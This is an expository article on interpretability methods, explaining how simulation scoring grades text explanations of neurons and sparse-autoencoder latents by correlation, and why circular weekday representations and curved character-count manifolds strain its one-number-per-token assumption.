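# Why simulation-based explanation scoring assumes one scalar activation per feature

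## How simulation scoring turns an explanation into one number per token

Simulation scoring grades a text explanation of some part of a neural network. A language model reads the explanation and predicts how strongly that part will respond to each token (a word or a piece of a word) in some new text. The grade is the correlation between these predictions and the part's actual responses. A team at OpenAI introduced the method in May 2023, and it is now one of the usual tests in interpretability, the field that studies what the numbers inside a trained network represent.

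A language model processes text layer by layer, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for every token. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from multiple other units and outputs a scalar, or single number. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 6,400 such neurons in each of its 48 layers.

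It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. Mostly they do not. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, put this down to superposition: a language model represents many more concepts than its activation vector has entries, so unrelated concepts end up sharing neurons. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is "polysemantic". The common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If $\phi(x)$ is the activation vector at token $x$, the SAE computes

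$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x)-b_d)+b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{\phi}(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix $W$, adds learned offsets, and applies ReLU, which sets every negative result to zero. This leaves $m$ numbers, most of them zero on any given token. The right-hand formula is the decoder. It multiplies each learned direction $d_i$ by its number $f_i(x)$ and adds up the results to approximate the original vector. Each entry $i$ of the dictionary is a latent. Zhang and Wang describe $d_i$ as specifying what the latent represents and $f_i(x)$ as measuring how much of it is present. Much of the literature also calls latents "features", which can be confusing because a feature in the ordinary sense is a property of the input that the model represents, while a latent is one entry in one trained dictionary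 and need not correspond to such a property.

The split into "what" and "how much" is based on the linear representation hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that a model represents each concept as one direction in the space of activation vectors, and that the concept's strength on a given token is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. If this is true of a concept, then once its direction is known, a single number per token fully describes how the model represents the concept there. The hypothesis is built into an SAE, since each latent can only add more or less of one fixed direction. Whether it holds for every concept is an empirical question. Days of the week are a well-known difficult case, because some models arrange them in a circle.

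### From explanation to predicted activations

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues wanted to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, far more than people could inspect by hand. Their procedure uses language models in three roles. The subject model is the one under study, here GPT-2 XL. The explainer writes a short description of a neuron, and the simulator uses that description to predict the neuron's activations. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator. Coauthor William Saunders devised the original simulation and scoring scheme.

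Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report that the team collected examples for the explainer by running 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through the subject model and recording every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, the team then selected the five excerpts with the highest single activations. A summary by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, gives 50,000 examples and the top 20, so the exact figures are a little uncertain. The explainer receives the selected excerpts in two columns, with tokens on the left and their activations, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, on the right. It then completes a sentence about what the neuron responds to.

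Lee and colleagues tried a prompt without the numbers in the right-hand column. It showed the explainer the plain excerpts, followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score rose from 0.172 to 0.212. With GPT-4, it stayed at 0.174. For these neurons, explanations written without graded values scored at least as well as those written with them, which suggests that the explanations mostly described which tokens activate a neuron and hardly described how strongly.

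Next comes the simulation itself. The simulator's prompt opens with a short account of the task (activations run from 0 to 10, and most are 0) and a few worked examples from other neurons. After these stand the explanation under test and a new piece of text. The slow way to proceed is to send one prompt per token and ask for its activation. The fast way is to list the whole text in one prompt with the word "unknown" in every activation slot. In both cases the experimenters look past any single answer to the probabilities that the simulator assigns to the numbers 0 to 10 at that slot. They rescale these probabilities so that they sum to one and take the expected value:

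$$\hat{a}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k \, p_t(k).$$

If the simulator gives a token a 10% chance of an 8, an 80% chance of a 9 and a 10% chance of a 10, the predicted activation is $0.8 + 7.2 + 1.0 = 9.0$. Averaging allows predictions that fall between the whole numbers from 0 to 10, but it hides how spread out the probabilities are. A simulator that gives 0 and 10 a 50% chance each produces the same prediction, 5, as one that gives 5 a 100% chance.

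### Correlating the two lists

After this step there are two numbers for every token, the true activation $a$ and the prediction $\hat{a}$. The simulation score is their Pearson correlation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives it in the form that OpenAI's released code uses, with the tokens of all the test sequences pooled into one long list. Let $\Delta_t = a_t - \bar{a}$ be the distance of the true activation on token $t$ from the average of the whole list (the bar marks an average), and let $\hat{\Delta}_t = \hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}}$ be the same for the prediction. Then

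$$r(a,\hat{a}) = \frac{\sum_t \Delta_t \hat{\Delta}_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \Delta_t^2 \,\times\, \sum_t \hat{\Delta}_t^2}}.$$

The numerator grows when the two lists rise above and fall below their averages on the same tokens, and the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. The result is 1 for a perfect increasing linear relation, 0 for no linear relation, and −1 for a perfect decreasing linear relation.

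The research group EleutherAI uses the example of a latent that activates on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose the text is "don't stop at stop signs", with each word treated as one token. The true activations are 0, 4, 0, 1, 0, and the simulator, given an accurate explanation, predicts 0, 9, 0, 1, 0. The true activations average 1 and the predictions average 2.

| Token | True $a$ | Predicted $\hat{a}$ | $a - \bar{a}$ | $\hat{a} - \bar{\hat{a}}$ | Product |
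|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| don't | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| stop | 4 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| at | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| stop | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| signs | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The products sum to 27. The squared deviations sum to 12 for the true activations and 62 for the predictions, so the score is $27/\sqrt{12 \times 62} \approx 0.99$.

Suppose the explanation is instead the less careful "the word stop", and the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0, 10, 0. The products sum to 30, the squared deviations of the predictions sum to 120, and the score is $30/\sqrt{12 \times 120} \approx 0.79$. This is a high score for an explanation that misses what the latent represents. EleutherAI makes this criticism more generally, saying that simulation scoring favors recall, so a broad explanation that covers all the true activations and many false ones can still score well.

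The accurate prediction in the table was off by a factor of about two on the first "stop", and this cost almost nothing. Correlation ignores shift and positive rescaling. Chen states it as a proposition: for every $\alpha > 0$ and every $\beta$,

$$r(a, \alpha\hat{a} + \beta) = r(a, \hat{a}).$$

Adding $\beta$ to every prediction also adds $\beta$ to their average, so the deviations stay the same. Multiplying every prediction by a positive $\alpha$ multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same amount. In the example, tripling every prediction and adding 2 gives 2, 29, 2, 5, 2, and the score is still 0.99. A negative $\alpha$ flips the score's sign. Stretching the predictions unevenly changes the score, even when it keeps their order. For example, squaring the original predictions gives 0, 81, 0, 1, 0 and a score of 0.97.

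This invariance makes the 0-to-10 scale workable for every neuron, even though one neuron's activations may peak at 0.3 and another's at 80, and the simulator has no information about either range. It also means that predicting the absolute level correctly does not raise an explanation's score. OpenAI's code includes a calibration step that maps the predictions back to the neuron's own units, but as Chen points out, this does not change the score when the fitted slope is positive.

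The choice of test text matters much more. Most neurons are inactive on most text, and if a neuron never activates in the test excerpts, its true activations are constant, so the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. Bills and colleagues therefore reported "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mixture of the neuron's most strongly activating excerpts and random ones. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Somewhat over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent, reached 0.8, and most of those were not very interesting.

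Even these modest scores may not reflect the explanations. The released files list each neuron's top-activating sequences before the random ones. Chen took 400 of the neurons and scored a rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity throughout the first five sequences. It averaged 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. He found the rule after looking at the data, so the comparison somewhat favors it. Still, any simulation score should be reported alongside an explanation-free baseline like this one, because knowing which excerpts activate the neuron most can be enough to raise a pooled correlation. Simulators do make some use of explanations, though. On ordinary text windows that gave no such hint, an open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real explanations of SAE latents and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

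An explanation can also score highly and still be wrong, as the "stop" example suggests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests GPT-4's explanations under a stricter reading, in which a neuron should activate on every string that refers to the stated concept and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

### Where the single number enters

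The assumption that one number per token is enough enters at three separate points, and fixing it at one would not fix it at the others.

The assumption of one scalar comes from the unit being explained. A neuron outputs a scalar, so a list with one number per token records its behaviour on a text without loss. The outputs of other units must first be reduced to this form. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, applied simulation scoring to image models, where one channel of a convolutional network produces a two-dimensional map of activations for each image. They took the mean of each map, which discarded where in the image the channel responded before any explanation was involved.

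The simulator's answer is also a single number. The simulator assigns probabilities to the eleven points on its scale, and taking the expected value reduces them to one number. This remains true however rich the explanation is. Oikarinen and Weng use richer explanations than most, weighted sums of up to ten concepts such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, and they recommend the format because it can model "the scalar nature of a neuron's activation". Their simulator multiplies each weight by the probability that the concept is present in the image and adds the results to get one number per image.

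The correlation step also requires a single number on each side, because Pearson's formula multiplies one deviation by another. Suppose the true and predicted activations were pairs of numbers, like coordinates on a map. One could correlate the first entries, correlate the second entries and average the two results. But rotating the axes would generally change that average, even though the points would stay in the same positions relative to one another. Vectors would therefore need a different comparison rule, and choosing one would mean deciding which differences should count. That decision is easy for scalars because shift and scale are the only differences to ignore.

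Scoring explanations this way made sense in 2023 because the objects to explain were neurons. A neuron outputs one number per token, so a score that compares one list of numbers with another fits it exactly. Atkinson and Feucht describe a related method, SASC (Summarize and Score), that includes the same restriction in its definition. SASC writes explanations for "text modules", which can be any function that maps text to a continuous scalar value. Examples include a neuron and the response of a small patch of brain tissue in a scan of somebody listening to a story.

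### From neurons to latents and directions

When SAEs came into use, researchers could apply the scoring procedure unchanged, because the quantity $f_i(x)$ in the encoder formula is one number per latent per token, like the output of a neuron. It is also never negative, so it fits a scale starting at 0. Chen lists several early SAE projects that used the same explain-and-simulate loop. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended automated explanation to far more latents and added detection and fuzzing, yes-or-no tests that take less compute, alongside simulation.

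The format has changed little since. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the scoring model, Google's Gemini Flash, is prompted to return an array of numbers from 0 (no activation) to 10 (very strong activation). The prompt mentions an SAE, whereas the 2023 version mentioned only neurons, and the model now writes out its numbers directly, which removes the step of computing an expected value from probabilities. The score is still the Pearson correlation. *NeuronScope* (2026), which studies neurons that respond to several unrelated things, defines its score the same way. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers models that process both images and text. For a neuron active on both, it averages two correlations, one over visual tokens and one over text tokens, with each token still contributing one number.

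The 2023 work had already gone beyond neurons in one experiment, which Leo Gao conceived and ran. If a neuron is polysemantic, it may have no short explanation, so it makes sense to look for other directions that do. A neuron corresponds to one axis of the space of activation vectors. A general direction $v$ is a weighted mixture of the axes. Its activation on token $t$ is the dot product $v \cdot x_t$, which multiplies the matching entries of $v$ and the activation vector $x_t$ and adds the results. This is again one number per token, so the entire scoring procedure applies to it.

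The search that Atkinson and Feucht describe starts from a random direction $v$. GPT-4 explains the direction and simulates its activations from the explanation, exactly as for a neuron. The search then holds the predictions $\hat{a}_t$ fixed and adjusts $v$ to raise their correlation with $v \cdot x_t$. With the predictions fixed, the Pearson correlation is a smooth function of $v$, so one can compute which small change in $v$ would raise it fastest. For those predictions, the direction with the highest correlation is the one that linear regression of the predictions on the activation vectors would find. GPT-4 then explains the adjusted direction and makes new predictions from the new explanation, and the cycle repeats.

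In layer 10, the directions found this way reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718. The average for that layer's neurons was 0.147, and 0.718 is better than roughly 98.5% of the neurons explained by the original method. The gap partly reflects the set-up, since the search adjusted its directions to raise this score, while the neurons were fixed. A high correlation also doesn't show that the model uses such a direction in its later layers. Ablation scoring, a variant that takes more compute, puts the predicted activations back into the model to see what changes. The result does support the claim that directions with short, fairly accurate explanations exist in places where the neurons have none, which is also the hope behind SAEs.

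The experiment applied simulation scoring to directions instead of single neurons, but each direction still had one scalar activation per token. The average score of 0.718 is taken over directions that each had their own explanation and list of predictions. Someone who suspected that two directions $u$ and $v$ belonged together could run the procedure on both, but would get two separate explanations and two scores. A sentence about how $u \cdot x_t$ and $v \cdot x_t$ vary together, for instance that one is always large when the other is near zero, could improve either score only to the extent that it helped predict that direction's activations from the text.

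## Weekdays on a circle: why no single number carries the angle

The best-known example of two directions that seem to belong together is how language models represent weekdays and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around one circle and the months in order around another. A day's place on its circle is an angle, and specifying that angle takes two coordinates.

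The word "linear" in that title was ambiguous. Chris Olah noted in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had come to mean both that each feature has a single direction and that features add and scale like vectors. A circle in a plane fits the second meaning but not the first. The conference version of the paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), adopts this distinction. Simulation scoring assumes a single direction per feature, so the circle is a problem for it even if everything else about linear representations holds.

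### How the circles turned up

Training penalises an SAE for every latent it activates, so two latents are a poor way to cover a circle, because both would have to be active on nearly every weekday token. A large SAE is more likely to learn many latents that point to different places on the circle, with neighbours pointing in similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore began their search by grouping latents by the angles between their directions, then looked for shapes within each group.

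For GPT-2 small, they used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the roughly 25,000 latents of an existing layer 7 SAE into 1,000 groups, and inspected about 500 of them by eye. Their own SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B had 65,536 latents, too many for that algorithm, so they linked each latent to the two whose directions were closest to its own, dropped links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each set of latents that remained connected as a group. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting groups. A fair range of cut-offs keeps the weekday latents together, but a much lower one merges them into one giant group and a much higher one splits them up.

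They then ran text through the SAE and kept only the contributions of one group's latents at a time, which gave a partial activation vector for every token on which that group was active. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. The partial vectors formed the circles when plotted along pairs of these directions. GPT-2 small had circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, and Mistral 7B had them for weekdays and months. In Mistral, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

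The clearest plots usually used the second and third PCA directions, because the first mostly tracked how strongly the whole group was active. Including the first direction makes the shape more like a cone than a flat ring.

### Testing whether two numbers belong together

Anyone can plot two unrelated quantities against each other, so a two-dimensional picture doesn't show that its axes belong together. Engels and colleagues wanted a definition that would rule out accidental pairings. They treat a feature as a function $f$ that gives a list of numbers for each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ split the list into two parts,

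$$Rf + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix},$$

whose probability distribution $p$ over text has at least one of these forms:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b).$$

In the left-hand form, $a$ and $b$ are independent, and the feature is "separable". Latitude and longitude might be separable, since a model that represents places needs both but they are two different facts about a place. The right-hand form is a "mixture". The term $\delta(b)$ means that $b$ is exactly zero on a share $w$ of the inputs, and these inputs never overlap with the rest. Dog breeds would be an example if each breed had its own direction and only one was active at a time. A feature is irreducible if no combination of rotation and shift produces either form.

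Real activations are noisy and never match these forms exactly, so the paper replaces the two conditions with two measurements. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min_R I(a;b),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing $a$ gives about $b$. The minimum runs over all rotations, in practice 1,000 angles. On a circle, knowing the horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one down to two values, and this remains true however one turns the axes, so $S$ stays well above zero. The mixture index is

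$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

In a plane, the measure is the largest share of points that lie close to a single straight line. "Close" means within $\epsilon$ times the points' typical distance from that line. A high value suggests that the cloud contains a simpler feature.

For GPT-2's weekday group, the separability index was 0.9506 bits and the mixture index, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, was 0.4750. In two artificial examples from the same paper, a distribution built to be reducible had 0.37 bits and a mixture index of 0.64, and one built to be irreducible had 2.68 bits and 0.18. The weekdays fall between them, so they don't clearly pass as irreducible. Gaps between the days are probably part of the reason. If the points sit in seven tight and equally common clusters, a line through two of the clusters includes 29% of the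 points.

The calendar groups do better when compared with the other groups. Engels and colleagues averaged both indices over several planes and ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 groups by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. A different combination of the indices put months at 105th, so they seem more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for settling a case. The same researchers also changed the angle inside a model and saw its answers to weekday sums change, which is better evidence that the circle is a unit.

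### Squeezing the circle into one number

Suppose an idealised model puts day $k$, counting Monday as 0 and Sunday as 6, at the angle $\theta_k = 2\pi k/7$ on a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days are then 51.4 degrees apart. Real models come fairly close. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured gaps of 44.33 to 59.81 degrees in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

These are the obvious candidates for the one number per token, apart from the radius, which is 1 for every day:

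| Day | Angle | Count from Monday | Count from Sunday | Cosine of angle | Cosine, negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 1 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | 2 | 3 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | 3 | 4 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Friday | 205.7° | 4 | 5 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | 5 | 6 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 6 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

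The radius doesn't identify the day. If it is 1 for all seven days, it has no variation and the score is undefined. In real models the radius does vary, but with something other than the day. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and found that the radius was 21 to 27% smaller when a prompt favoured both days equally than when it clearly favoured one. An explanation such as "shrinks when the day is uncertain" could therefore describe the radius quite well without mentioning any weekday.

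Numbering the days gives each day its own value, but the score then depends on where the count wraps around. Suppose the true list counts from Monday and the simulator counts from Sunday, as many calendars do. Both are correct. The products of the deviations sum to 7 and the squared deviations sum to 28 in each list, so the correlation is $7/28 = 0.25$. Six of the seven days differ only by a constant shift of one, which doesn't affect the correlation, so Sunday alone brings the score down from 1. If the two counts start three days apart, the score is −0.5.

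A perfect score is possible if the explanation specifies that days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. But predicting 0 for a Sunday is then the largest possible error, even though Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle. This happens because Pearson's formula uses ordinary subtraction, which puts 6 and 0 six steps apart, while arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock, would put them one step apart.

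That leaves projection, which records how far each point lies along a chosen axis through the centre. With the axis through Monday, this is the cosine in the table, which gives the same value to Tuesday and Sunday, to Wednesday and Saturday, and to Thursday and Friday. Turning the axis by about 13 degrees towards Tuesday breaks these ties, but the order from top to bottom is then Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, with Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

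No cleverer formula would fix this. Let $h(\theta)$ be any continuous code that assigns one number to each point of the circle, and define

$$g(\theta) = h(\theta) - h(\theta + \pi),$$

the difference between the numbers at two opposite points. Half a turn later the same two points have swapped roles, so $g(\theta + \pi) = -g(\theta)$. A continuous function that goes from some value to minus that value must pass through zero on the way, and wherever $g$ is zero, two opposite points share a number. So a continuous one-number code of a circle is never one-to-one, and the points it confuses include a pair as far apart as the circle allows. Day numbers avoid the confusion only because they jump between Sunday and Monday.

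This argument doesn't apply to a model that uses only seven points of the circle, because each point can have its own number. But no numbering from one to seven gives every pair of neighbouring days consecutive numbers. If consecutive numbers always belong to neighbouring days, the first and last days numbered are also neighbours on the circle, but their numbers are six apart. Any other numbering gives some consecutive numbers to days that aren't neighbours.

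### What a score on one axis rewards

In practice, the simulator will be predicting a projection, with the low values cut off for a latent. Its scale has no negative numbers, but it can predict $5 + 5\cos\theta$ instead of $\cos\theta$ without lowering the score.

The following scores assume that the simulator follows each explanation literally and that the test contains only weekday tokens, with every day equally common.

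| Explanation | Score against cosine | Score with negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "Monday" | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| "Sunday, Monday and Tuesday" | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Correct value for each day | 1 | 1 |

The label "Monday" scores fairly well, and adding the two neighbouring days brings the score close to the maximum. A full description of how the activation falls towards Thursday and Friday and rises again scores higher than the list of three days. On text where weekdays are rare, even a label with little detail scores fairly well. If a latent follows the cut-off cosine and is zero on everything else, "a day of the week" scores about 0.64 and "Monday" about 0.75.

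None of this tests whether the days form a circle. Suppose an explanation says instead that they lie along a straight line, with Monday at one end, then Tuesday and Sunday together, then Wednesday and Saturday, then Thursday and Friday. If it gives the right distances along the line, it predicts the same seven numbers as a correct description of the circle and also scores 1, so the true activations cannot distinguish the two explanations.

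OpenAI's search for easily explained directions, as Atkinson and Feucht describe it, doesn't solve this problem either. If GPT-4 explains some direction in the weekday plane as "Monday", the best the search can do within that plane is rotate that one direction until it points at Monday, which gives a score of 0.58.

### Scoring two axes separately

The natural fix is to use both coordinates as targets. One is $\cos\theta$, which peaks on Monday, and the other is $\sin\theta$, which peaks a quarter of a week later, shortly before Wednesday. The simulator predicts a list of values for each target from the same explanation, and the score is the average of the two correlations.

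This works if the explanation specifies the axes. "The days form an evenly spaced ring in calendar order; the first axis peaks on Monday and the second just before Wednesday" gives a simulator enough to calculate both lists, and both correlations are 1. The straight-line explanation now fails because a simulator can't use it to tell Tuesday from Sunday on the second axis.

Now leave out the second half of that sentence. The remaining claim, that the days form an evenly spaced ring in calendar order, is still true. But the simulator has to put Monday somewhere, and if it is off by an angle $\varphi$ it predicts $\cos(\theta - \varphi)$ where the truth is $\cos\theta$. By a standard identity,

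$$\cos\theta_k \cos(\theta_k - \varphi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\varphi + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\theta_k - \varphi).$$

The last term sums to zero over the seven days, so the products sum to $\tfrac{7}{2}\cos\varphi$. The squared deviations of each list sum to $\tfrac{7}{2}$, so the score is exactly $\cos\varphi$. The second axis gives the same result. An error of one day lowers the score from 1 to 0.62. At 90 degrees the score is 0, and at 180 degrees it is −1, although each of these predictions has the seven days in the right arrangement.

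If the simulator puts the days in the correct order around the ring but picks its starting angle at random, its average score is 0. The scrambled order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday scores 0 on both axes for every starting angle. So without fixed axes, the correct ring scores no higher on average than this scrambled one. If the simulator goes round the ring in the wrong direction, the correlations on the two axes have opposite signs and average to 0, even though a mirror image preserves the distance between every pair of days.

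Separate correlations are too lenient in another way, because each one ignores the scale of its own list. An explanation that describes an ellipse ten times as wide as it is tall therefore scores the same as one that describes a circle.

For an ideal circle, the model supplies no natural pair of axes. The points spread out equally in every direction of the plane, so the pair that PCA returns depends on accidents of the sample. SAEs also have no natural choice of directions here. When Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a single circle, the directions learned with ten latents spread out around it.

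A deeper reason for this may lie in the text that models learn from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry produces the circle in word embedding models, simpler systems that learn one vector per word, and find that the predictions also match large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other kinds of symmetry, with the months as the case of a twelve-step cycle. Moving every month forward by one turns the circle by 30 degrees, and no axis through the centre stays in place under that turn. So to the extent that the symmetry holds, it both puts the months on a circle and gives no reason to start an axis at one month rather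 than another. Real calendars aren't perfectly symmetrical (weekends differ from weekdays, and December from most months), so a particular model might still have a preferred axis.

One English sentence was enough to specify the whole ring, and a simulator could work out either coordinate from it, so language isn't the obstacle. A target with only one axis doesn't show the ring, and with two axes, a true description can get no credit because of how the axes were chosen. Scores that compare distances between days, or that first rotate the prediction to best fit the target, would not depend on the choice of axes.

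### Whether one direction is usually enough

All this matters less if circles are rare, or if the weekday circle is really seven separate features that happen to sit in a ring. Olah takes the second possibility seriously in his note for Anthropic. Each point on a circle defines a ray from the centre, and each ray behaves like an ordinary one-direction feature with a fixed meaning. He finds it plausible that any multi-dimensional feature can be understood as a collection of one-dimensional ones. He thinks continuity would favour the multi-dimensional reading. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence that it represents the points between the two days.

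Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted towards the previous day, and "very late" towards the next. But Gupta and colleagues found that the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B were small, at most 6.30 degrees for explicit clock times, and that phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day also left the model's guesses about the hour almost unchanged.

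They also studied tens of thousands of excerpts from ordinary web text, each ending in a weekday. At first, the points for any one day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius. The researchers then made seven versions of each excerpt, one ending in each day, and subtracted their average to remove the effect that the preceding text has on all days alike. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters remained. They interpret these as seven discrete states arranged in a circle, with nothing meaningful on the arcs between them. This seems right for the names of the days, though the "weekend" tokens in Mistral's gap between Saturday and Sunday are slight evidence against it. Gupta and colleagues also caution that weekdays are themselves discrete, and that a continuous quantity such as colour may turn out differently.

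One-number scores look much better if there are only seven states. A latent whose encoder subtracts 0.7 from the cosine before setting negative values to zero is active only on Monday. Its label "Monday" then scores 1 instead of 0.71. Seven such latents, each labeled with its day, would together identify the day on every token, and each would score 1 under simulation scoring.

The seven labels leave out the order of the days. Jake Mendel argues this in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. He thinks the interesting finding is that the days lie in calendar order, and that perfect descriptions of every latent would still not explain their placement. If a model had the days in scrambled order around the circle, its seven latents could still have exactly the same activations, labels and perfect scores.

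How often this comes up is harder to say. The 2024 version of the circle paper contains an argument that it should be uncommon. Under superposition, a model has to tolerate a small overlap $\delta$ between its features. If each feature may use up to $d_{\max}$ dimensions of a $d$-dimensional space, Engels and colleagues show that there is room for at least

$$\frac{1}{d_{\max}}\, e^{C (d/d_{\max}^2)\,\delta^2}$$

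of them, where $C$ is a constant. Going from one dimension to two divides the exponent by four, which is an enormous loss, so they expect models to spend extra dimensions only on concepts that need them. The formula is only a guaranteed minimum, however. As the 2025 version points out, the best available upper limit is exponentially larger, and the true cost could be much smaller than this suggests.

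Engels and colleagues found only two circles in the roughly 2,000 groups they inspected in Mistral 7B. Mendel suspects a streetlight effect, since a circle can be shown in a two-dimensional plot and researchers already knew to look for one from small networks trained on modular arithmetic. Engels and colleagues leave open why they found so few. Their clustering may have been too weak, they may have failed to recognise some of the high-scoring groups, most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, or there may not be many such features.

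## Character counts and years: a curve split among many latents

Quantities such as the year or the number of characters in a line of text take many more values than the seven weekday names, and language models often place these values along a curve. A feature manifold is the curve or surface that activation vectors trace as a quantity varies, and an input's position is where it lies on that manifold. SAEs tend to split a feature manifold among many latents, and simulation scoring then grades each latent separately.

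The best-studied curve comes from a model predicting line breaks. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict when a line is full. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives tokens without character counts, so it has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits.

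The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the layer 2 activation vectors of all tokens with that count. The 150 average vectors lie along a curve. The curve has one intrinsic dimension, since the count alone specifies a position on it, but it twists through several directions. Six PCA directions account for 95% of the variance.

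### Why the curve bends

A straight line would separate the character counts poorly, though it looks simpler than a curve. Neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise. With 150 counts in a row, either the vector for 150 becomes enormous compared with the vector for 1, or neighbouring counts blur together. Longer vectors would not help much, because the model rescales its activation vectors between layers, which leaves mainly their directions. The directions of points on one straight line span at most 180 degrees, however far the line extends.

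At the other extreme, the model could give every count its own perpendicular direction. This separates the counts well but takes 150 dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues say it would not be robust to noise in the count. The curve is a compromise between the two. They illustrate it with an artificial set of points, each similar to its near neighbours and perpendicular to all the others, which they project onto the best-fitting five dimensions. After the projection, the similarity between two points falls below zero as they move apart, then rises above it again and keeps alternating, where before it stayed at zero. The points form a rippled curve. The real count vectors have the same pattern.

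Bending also lets the model compare the current character count with the line width. An attention head compares tokens by applying learned matrices to their vectors and taking a dot product. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The dot product is then large exactly when the line is nearly full. If the count and the width were each a single number, the matrices could only rescale them, and their product would keep growing instead of peaking near the end of the line. The model uses several such heads with different offsets because one head produces similar outputs when 5 characters are left and when 17 are left.

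The arrangement of the counts is part of how the model breaks lines, so an explanation that omits it is incomplete.

### Ten latents for 150 counts

Gurnee and colleagues started from latents rather than from the curve. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, with a dictionary of 10 million latents. On one token they noticed two latents that seemed to respond to position in the line, one at counts of about 35 to 55 and the other at about 45 to 65. They searched for similar latents and found ten, which respond to successive, overlapping ranges that are wider at higher counts. For most counts, about two are active. In this arrangement, called tiling, many latents cover one feature manifold, and each is active on a small stretch of it.

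Adding up only the ten latents' contributions reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Dictionaries of three sizes learned very similar ranges, so the larger ones did not cut the curve into ever finer pieces. There was some splitting within a range, however. Three latents all respond at about 20 to 45 characters, one at every line width, one mostly in text with long lines, and one mostly when the line is almost full.

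This leaves two descriptions, both of which the paper regards as valid. One lists ten latents and how strongly each responds at each count. The other describes a curve and an attention head that rotates it. Using only the latents carries what the paper calls a "complexity tax", because the rotation then becomes a long table of interactions between individual latents. The geometric description is shorter but takes more work to find, and the paper expresses doubt about how far it extends to concepts with no obvious quantity to measure along the curve.

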